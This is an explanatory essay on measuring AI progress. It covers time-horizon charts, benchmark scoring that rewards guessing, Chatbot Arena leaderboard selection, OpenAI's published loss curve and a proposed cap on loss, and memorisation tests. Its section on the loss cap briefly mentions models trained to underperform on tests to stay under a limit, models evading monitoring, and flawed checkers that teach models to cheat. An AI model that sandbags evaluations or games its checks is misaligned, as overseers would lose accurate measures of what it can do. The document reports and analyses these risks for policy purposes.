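*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task models can handle with figures OpenAI and Google have published for their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based horizons are extrapolated from ECI scores to METR horizons, so they are less certain than direct measurements. Internal work may also include requests that nobody could have fulfilled. Still, a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss as a conversion error, and it fits METR's expectation that horizons for different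 kinds of valuable work will differ by several orders of magnitude. The charts are misleading mainly when readers treat a horizon for self-contained tasks as a forecast for all work.

### Order and distance

Critics of these scales also raise a more basic objection, that even with perfect tasks, a scale can rank models correctly without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose three models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. The second gap is twice as large as the first in hours, but the two gaps are equal in doublings. The test results alone do not determine which unit measures ability.

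Treating every hour of time horizon as an equal gain in ability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 added about seven, so this one upgrade would be a larger advance than all previous progress in AI. METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal multiples, but it is also an assumption that each doubling is an equal gain in ability.

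The distances between models in a capability index depend on the assumed S-curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 73%. A curve of another shape might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The distances also depend on the choice of benchmarks, since people write new ones to separate current models. Many mathematics and coding benchmarks appeared at the same time as reasoning models, which may have made progress look faster than it would have on a broader set.

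Nguyen and Fithian tested part of the objection by using METR's data to estimate how difficult each task is for AI and comparing that with how long it takes people. On a logarithmic scale of time, difficulty rose almost in a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This only partly answers the critics, because the difficulty estimates also come from an S-curve.

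Defenders can also reply that many uses of the scales do not need a true unit of ability. An employer who wants to know whether a model can take over a day-long task can use a measurement in hours, whatever it implies about intelligence. The speed of a trend can also be well established even when its level is not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks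 to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that the recent acceleration in the ECI also appears in METR's horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, shows no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML allows five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Their agreement is good evidence of faster progress in those fields. None of the four measures supports a claim that one model is twice as capable as another.

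### Marking that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so "I don't know" scores the same as an error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that this encourages guessing. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better. Nearly all of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

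In general, with confidence c and a penalty of k points for an error,

value of a guess = c − k(1 − c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct, c, is above k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in a benchmark's instructions, so that every model has a rule for when to answer.

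In a post about the paper, OpenAI illustrated the effect with results from two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column applies a one-point penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. It is also wrong about three times as often.

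This incentive can affect a model even if it is never trained on benchmark questions. Developers who choose between versions by accuracy will tend to keep the one that guesses. The effect is more direct when reinforcement learning uses the same scoring rule as its reward, because training then makes right answers more probable but gives a refusal no more reward than a mistake.

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is accurate, and fine-tuning can make it less accurate. The right penalty also depends on the use, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than a bad title suggestion. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and missing answers separately, as in the table, lets readers apply their own penalty.

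### Publishing the best of many

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it launched Llama 4.

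Choosing a model by its score can inflate that score substantially here. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. To see how much chance matters on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them.

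Private testing also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. They also fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a mixture that was 70% Arena data. A company that sees more of the site's requests can therefore train for them, which raises the score without necessarily improving the model elsewhere.

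The site's operators disputed several of the paper's figures and replied that a published model keeps collecting new votes. Those votes correct a score that was high at first by luck, but not one that is high because a company tuned the model to the tastes of the site's visitors, since the new voters share those tastes.

Llama 4 became the best-known case because Meta advertised a score from a different version than the one it released. When Meta announced the Maverick model in April 2025, it cited an Arena score of 1417, which an experimental chat version had earned and which put it in second place. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

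## Comparing loss with capability across released models

Arena scores, exam results and time horizons describe finished models. Researchers have mostly had to train their own small models to relate such scores to next-token loss, because leading companies rarely publish their losses. OpenAI made an exception on November 22, 2026, when it published losses for 13 base models tested on the company's own code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, replied on December 4 with the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders can now compare the losses of well-known models with their benchmark scores, and the two measures often rank the models differently.

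### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values, all of them approximate. The last two rows of the table convert them into perplexity and into the probability that a model typically gave the actual next token (a geometric mean).

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | First model with major new mathematics | Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |
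|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Typical probability of the actual token | 37% | 40% | 47% | 50% |

The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is per token, so over a function of 100 tokens, the later model assigns the actual code about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 did.

Pachocki treats this number as the best guide to the course of AI progress. If the intelligence of these systems comes from training a predictor, and other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence, then progress in prediction determines how fast the systems improve overall. For example, a model can learn from surface patterns in source code that a bracket will close, but to predict which variable a function returns, it has to keep track of what the function does. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can lower its loss further only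 by getting better at harder predictions of this kind.

His evidence is that new abilities appeared as the loss fell. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, he associates GPT-3.5's value with fluent conversation. Raschka also finds it striking how well the loss still correlates with perceived performance in real use. But nearly everything about language models has improved since 2022, so any quantity that fell in that time would correlate with rising ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A better test uses models whose losses and abilities changed at different times, and OpenAI's series contains several.

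### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.15 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and about one year at the later pace.

The exact ratio is uncertain. METR, which published the analysis, puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The steep line is based on the few models that OpenAI released in nine months. The shallow line also fits the earlier models poorly. GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, more than the 0.07 that the line gives for the whole period up to February 2026. The loss then stayed on a long plateau, briefly interrupted by GPT-4.5, a larger model, before it began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3.

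A chart of loss against date cannot show why loss fell, because more computing power, better data and better algorithms could each have lowered it. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against the number of operations used in training, which would at least separate the effect of computing power from the other causes.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own capability index changed pace when the loss suddenly fell, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. One might expect such a fall to show up in a capability index, because METR considers a base model's loss likely to reflect at least some aspects of intelligence. In a rough check using Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI's models gained about 11 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December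 2025, and about 13 or 14 points a year from then until GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. This increase in pace is modest at most, and uncertainty in the scores could account for it.

On December 5, Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues suggested as an explanation that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. Both indexes let a model write as much as it needs, so it can score higher by using its tokens better, even if its base model predicts text no better than before. Kinniment and her colleagues think the balance between progress from better text prediction and progress from better token use has shifted over time at OpenAI.

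The index could then stay smooth even if the contribution of better prediction grew sharply. In an invented example, better prediction adds 1 point to the index in 2025 and 7 in 2026, while better use of tokens adds 10 points in 2025 and 4 in 2026. The index rises by 11 points in both years.

This account holds only if one source of progress slowed down at about the time the other sped up. That is possible, because companies divide limited staff and computing power between the two, but it is also a convenient coincidence. METR presents the account as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by allowing every model the same small number of output tokens. If it is right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should start rising faster in 2026.

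Another possibility is that the index has become less sensitive. Epoch AI's 90% interval is about 3 points wide for o1 and almost 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, as one would expect if few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the newest models. An acceleration that lasted only a few months could be too small to detect with that much uncertainty. A longer one would be detectable, so scores from 2027 should help show whether progress has accelerated.

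The indexes did speed up earlier. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI's top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread of notes, splits this trend by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores kept their old pace until late 2025, then also began rising about twice as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, although others credit the help that coding agents give to AI developers.

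For OpenAI's models, the index began rising faster while the loss was nearly flat. Later, the loss began falling faster, but the index stayed roughly on trend. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the base model's loss alone determines how fast the index rises.

### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan makes the same point with pairs of models, using scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it predicts text better, but it scores 137 to o3's 149. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, lists the scores.

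A company's internal index is weak evidence for a claim about its competitor. Epoch AI's public index is a useful check and also supplies scores for some other pairs.

| Earlier or simpler model | Later or reasoning model | Difference in loss | Kaplan's scores | Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | Almost none | 127 and 142.5 | 129 and 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | o3 | GPT-4.5 is lower | 137 and 149 | 138 and 147 |
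| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | None, same base model | | 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | Small | | 126 and 153 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Small | | 138 and 159 |

In the two pairs that Kaplan chose, the gaps in public scores are somewhat smaller but in the same direction, and the uncertainty intervals within each pair do not overlap. The DeepSeek pair gives the cleanest comparison because both models started from the same base model and therefore have the same pretraining loss. Any difference between them comes from post-training or from R1's longer answers.

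Results like these follow from how OpenAI measures the loss. The company runs the base model, before reinforcement learning, over existing code without letting the model reason first. Pachocki notes in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the measured perplexity. The loss therefore does not reflect any gain from teaching a model to reason.

The pairs show that someone who knows only a model's loss can be badly wrong about what the finished model can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, for example, are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's scale, which is about two years of progress at the recent pace. Pachocki can still answer that o1 drew out intelligence already present from pretraining, and that a better base model would have given reinforcement learning more to draw out. The pairs do not refute this.

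The pairs also make the problem look more common than it is. The introduction of reasoning models, which separates GPT-4o from o1, was probably the largest single change in post-training since ChatGPT. Loss might be a better guide to capability among reasoning models, and a fair estimate requires measuring many of them on the same text.

### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

The losses on OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves cannot be compared directly because each company measured its models on its own data. Each loss includes the entropy of the text, which nobody knows, so a model with a loss of 0.76 on one text may be further from the best possible prediction than a model with a loss of 1.00 on the other. Different tokenizers would distort the comparison further.

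The shapes of the curves are a little more informative. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Even the slopes can't be compared directly, because the same improvement in a model can lower the loss by different amounts on code and on prose.

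A shared test set would remove most of the difficulty. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. The companies would have to let that party run their base models, or test the models themselves on a secret text under supervision, but open-weight models could be tested without anyone's permission.

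### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and a downloadable base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, adjusted it so that the choice of tokenizer did not matter, and fitted

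predicted ECI = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The constant c estimates how many points higher a model would score if it came out a year later but its base model predicted text equally well. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The estimate is 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

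If two laboratories release models a year apart and both base models have the same loss, Ivanov's formula predicts that the later model will score about 7 points higher. If the later base model also has lower loss, by the usual amount for a year of progress, the gap should be around 13 points. Roughly half of that improvement therefore came without better next-token prediction.

The regression holds the same thing constant as Kaplan's pairs do, but across many models instead of a few striking ones. It also avoids several faults of the company charts. All the models were tested on the same text, which is newer than all their training data, so none could have memorised it. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Simple changes to the method changed the result only slightly. More drastic ones, such as using models from a single company, changed it more, but 52% stayed within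 the error bars.

The comparison cannot show what produced the 6.9 points, because release date is a proxy for every improvement over those 18 months that the loss does not capture. Obvious candidates include better reinforcement learning, longer answers, more practice on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and training on answers written by stronger models. Some of the improvement may have happened before post-training, since the experiments on weight decay and on the length of pretraining found that two base models with the same loss can respond differently to fine-tuning.

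Nineteen models is also a small sample for separating the effect of loss from that of release date, since newer models tend to have lower losses. Several come from the same companies and share methods, so they are less informative than 19 independent cases. The ratio also compares different groups, because its numerator describes all 19 models and its denominator only the record-setting ones. Ivanov cites 16.6 points a year for the overall frontier, including closed models, which would make the share 42%. Epoch AI's page gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the denominator depends on the method and the period.

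Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading closed models. OpenAI's history suggests that the share of capability gain that comes at a nearly constant loss can vary widely. It was almost all of the company's gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has been much less since early 2026.

### Code, tokenizers and the small test set

Critics have raised three doubts about OpenAI's chart, which matter more now that the company has proposed using the measure for safety standards.

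Recent models train on more code than earlier ones did, so loss measured on code could fall quickly even if the models' general ability to predict text were improving at the old pace. Ivanov tested this on the open-weight models with three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each containing three datasets. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and the share of progress at fixed loss was about the same with each. Losses on individual datasets agreed less closely.

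That weakens the objection but does not refute it. A strong correlation across models of very different sizes is compatible with one company's models drifting towards code over time. Among much smaller models, testing on code instead of web text reversed a comparison between two training corpora. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same 13 losses measured on ordinary prose. If the February 2026 break appeared there too, a shift towards code would not explain it.

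GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI changed to o200k with GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary tends to give longer tokens, which have a higher loss each. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted this code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. The difference equals about two years of the slow trend.

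Such an error would make the models after GPT-4 look worse than they were and exaggerate the plateau. The true decline before 2026 might have been closer to 0.04 a year than 0.022, and the later acceleration might have been about fourfold instead of sevenfold. The change could not have created the acceleration, because it happened almost two years earlier. The 5% figure is illustrative, and OpenAI may have made the correction.

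Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shape. If the sample has only 100,000 tokens and the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.005, while the loss has fallen by 0.15 since GPT-4. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the differences between models are more reliable because all the models are tested on the same code.

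A small sample is more likely to mislead by being unrepresentative. It may come from a few projects written in one company's style, and a model trained on similar code would do better there than elsewhere. Repeated use could also inflate the results. OpenAI calls this its current main evaluation dataset, which suggests that its researchers use it to choose between designs, and that would favor designs that happen to do well on it, as happens with benchmarks. The effect should be small compared with 0.15, but measuring it would require a fresh sample.

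These doubts don't restore the link between loss and capability. Correcting for the tokenizer might reveal some extra progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but no correction to the test text can affect the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, because they share a base model. The doubts mainly concern how sharply OpenAI's pretraining improved in 2026, and it is fairly certain that it did improve.

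### A limit on the loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified degree. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down together. KIberblick describes Pachocki's proposal as an answer to the question, left open at the time, of how to measure the industry's speed.

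Loss has several advantages for this purpose. It is a number, so companies have less room for interpretation than with a promise to write a convincing safety case. Developers can compute it during pretraining, before they train the model to act as an agent. It has no ceiling that current models are about to reach, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that it has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

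A limit on the loss also takes better algorithms into account, unlike a limit on computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, and some of these still advanced the frontier of capability. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed all of these models, whereas a limit on the loss could have stopped a model that reached it with less computation.

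Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Without a link to particular dangers or a known minimum, it is hard to decide what loss a limit should be set at. For example, a model with a loss of 0.70 has almost no room to improve if the entropy of OpenAI's test code is 0.65, but if the entropy is 0.40, most of the possible improvement since GPT-4 is still to come.

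Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also supports shared measures for pacing, but he has three objections to using loss as a limit.

The main objection to a cap on loss is that it misses reinforcement learning. A cap set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The evidence is strong because it holds on both Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's private one. Ivanov's result suggests that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, if open-weight models are a fair guide. But that estimate comes from years in which base models were free to improve. Under a cap, reinforcement learning might run out of things to improve, which would slow companies more than estimated, or they might put so much more effort into it that the cap would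 slow them less.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov, like Larsen and colleagues, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Less drastically, a company could train a model to put 14% of its probability on a meaningless token at every position. This would shrink all its other probabilities by the same factor and raise its loss by 0.15. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then appear level with GPT-4, and a short program that discarded the meaningless token would completely restore the model.

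An auditor who could inspect the training method would notice either trick. Larsen and colleagues expect such auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Changes that a company might make for good reasons are harder to judge, because whether they count as cheating would depend on the company's motives. For example, a company might adopt a new tokenizer, train with multi-token or masked prediction, or add data that happen to raise the loss on the test text.

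Finally, Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and he cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This fits findings on flawed checkers that teach models to cheat. The size of the shift is a guess, however. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much useful reinforcement learning as they can, and the computing power freed by a cap would matter only if spending more on reinforcement learning still brought gains.

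Larsen and colleagues, AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, take Kaplan's first objection further. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap. They still support the proposal because it would gain some time and companies could tighten the rules later. They think the gap is a reason to add other limits but doesn't make this one harmful.

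Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do while waiting. If researchers kept inventing better training methods without using them on large models, a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up with the old trend very quickly. They concede that nearly every plan to slow AI development has some version of this problem, and they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

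As well as the loss, Kaplan would track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's suggestion that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger ones. A score for finished models would have caught o3, which a cap on the loss would have missed. But evaluators can score a finished model only after the company has built it, and the score depends on how hard they try to get its best performance. A company could also train its model to underperform on the tests to stay under the limit.

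## Testing whether a model reproduces its training text

Ivanov tested the open-weight models on text newer than their training data because a model can have a low loss on a passage it has simply stored. Researchers also study such storage because a model may repeat someone's private details or long stretches of a copyrighted book. Memorisation means that the model has encoded a particular training passage, and an unusually high probability for that passage is a sign of it. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage, which doesn't always succeed because a model can encode text that no known prompt brings out.

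### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

The most common test takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and prompts the model with the first 50. The model then generates 50 more by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If all 50 match the original, the passage counts as extracted. The model's memorisation rate is the share of tested passages that are extracted.

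*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (October 2026) still uses this exact-match rule, with 16, 32 or 50 tokens on each side of the cut. It tests Pythia and GPT-2 XL, which are old but have open weights and documented training data. The test requires the training text so that the output can be compared with it.

Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so a small difference from the training text can make a model fail the test. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show that Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, fails on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* because its greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. But chatbots usually draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. When Llama 1 13B draws from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it reproduces the passage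 exactly 14.3% of the time.

### The probability of the whole passage

Hayes and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version of the test in 2025. It replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability that the model writes the whole suffix, meaning the part of the passage that it has to complete. This follows directly from the next-token loss on the suffix:

p(suffix) = e^(−number of tokens × mean loss)

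A program therefore needs only one pass over the passage and no generated text. Small differences per token compound, as they did with the ten-token answers earlier, and over 50 tokens the effect is much stronger:

| Probability of each token | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of all 50 tokens | 0.001% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 61% |

The two versions of the test can disagree in either direction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 passes the greedy test, because no other token can be more probable, but it writes the full 50 tokens in only about one random attempt in 200. The results for the *Gatsby* passage disagree in the opposite direction. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the probability of its suffix is at least 0.001, which requires a typical probability of at least 0.87 per token over 50 tokens.

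A copy that differs from the original by one comma raises the same privacy and copyright concerns as an exact copy. Near-verbatim tests therefore allow a small edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the original. For the *Gatsby* passage, the probability that the model generates either the exact text or one of two near-copies is at least 35.8%.

Adding up the probabilities of all near-copies is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token suffix differ from it in at most two places. Generating 100,000 random continuations for each passage would give a reliable estimate but take a great deal of computation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead keep only about 20 of the most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough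 to the original. The true probability of generating a near-copy is at least this sum.

With the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2, 2.57% of Wikipedia passages passed the near-verbatim test, compared with 1.42% for exact copies. Exact-match tests miss some passages for which the model had more than an 85% chance of producing a near-copy, because it had no chance of producing the exact text.

### Why a match alone proves little

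A model can also reproduce a training passage without having memorised it, most obviously when a user includes the passage in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this on a version of Olmo 2 tuned to follow instructions, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both kinds equally often.

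Some serious methods can also count a sentence as memorised when the model never saw it in training. One searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the search finds a short enough prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that it also does so for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't establish that it did.

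Other text is predictable enough that a model can produce it without having memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training document that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do the multiplication will write all 31 digits correctly whether or not it saw them in training.

Code has a lot of standard phrasing, so a model is more likely to reproduce it without having trained on it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model that trained further on certain code with a reference model that did not. The reference model also reproduced much of the code nearly word for word. Only 0.3% to 1.0% of the samples were reproduced by the further-trained model but not by the reference model. These figures may underestimate memorization, because the reference model could have seen near-identical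 code in its own training data.

### A threshold set by unseen text

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. They start with the passages they want to examine and collect a second set, the controls, which the model cannot have seen but which resemble the first set in source, format and length. They score both sets in exactly the same way, for example by the probability of the suffix. Then they choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, the chance of wrongly calling an unseen passage memorised. With N controls, they calculate

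K = α × (N + 1), rounded down

and use the Kth highest control score as the threshold. A passage counts as memorised only if it scores above that.

With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, K is 5, so a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control. If the passage was unseen, its score comes from the same distribution as the controls' scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a passage raises the controls' scores as much as the passage's, so the threshold rises too and nothing passes.

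The researchers applied this to the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when its training data end, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model got 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue with the next 10 or the next 50. With greedy decoding, the results were:

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
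|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Baseline from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Baseline as a share of the matches | 24% | 5% |

Ordinary predictability can account for about a quarter of the 7.54% reproduction rate on training passages, so testing only those passages could overstate memorisation. The test does not identify which of the reproduced passages were merely predictable. At 50 tokens, the baseline is almost zero because the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

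The researchers also tested for memorisation using the probability of the suffix instead of a greedy match. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, they found memorisation in 2.64% of the passages with 50-token suffixes but only 1.06% with 10-token suffixes. Short suffixes therefore give weaker evidence of memorisation, even though they produce more matches. The standard 50-token test rarely mistakes predictable Wikipedia text for memorised text, but it flagged only 0.74% of the passages, so it missed most of the memorisation that the probability-based test detected.

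The guarantee depends on how closely the two sets match. An article about events in 2024 may be harder to predict just because the training data doesn't cover those events, which would set the threshold too low. The guarantee also applies to one passage at a time, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should produce about five false alarms. A passage that the test does not flag may still be stored in the model in a form that this prompt did not elicit.

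### Whole books in Llama 3.1 70B

A single book has no large population of similar texts to sample from, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of four books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a book that the same author published after the data were collected. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the same series. At closely spaced positions in each book, the researchers computed the probability that the model would generate the next 50 tokens given the previous 50. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

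New books quote old texts, however. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which would have pushed the threshold far too high, so the researchers first removed such quotations from the controls. They did not remove quotations from the older books, so a quoted passage still counts towards the total for the book it appears in, even if the model learned it elsewhere.

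The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Over 50 tokens, 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a typical probability of 38% per token. No 50-token passage in the four authors' new writing had a higher probability than that. The table gives the share of each older book covered by passages above its threshold, and the share still covered when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| | Above the threshold | At least 100,000 times above it |
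|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed. The other three results do not depend much on borderline passages, since most of the coverage remains with the stricter threshold. However, these three results have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because each threshold comes from a single control book.

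Most of this text would never appear in practice. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, one could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore want to reserve "extractable" for passages that both meet the threshold and can be recovered in a realistic number of attempts. By this usage, the model has memorised most of the novel, but most of that memorised text is not extractable.

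### Text that researchers removed from the training data

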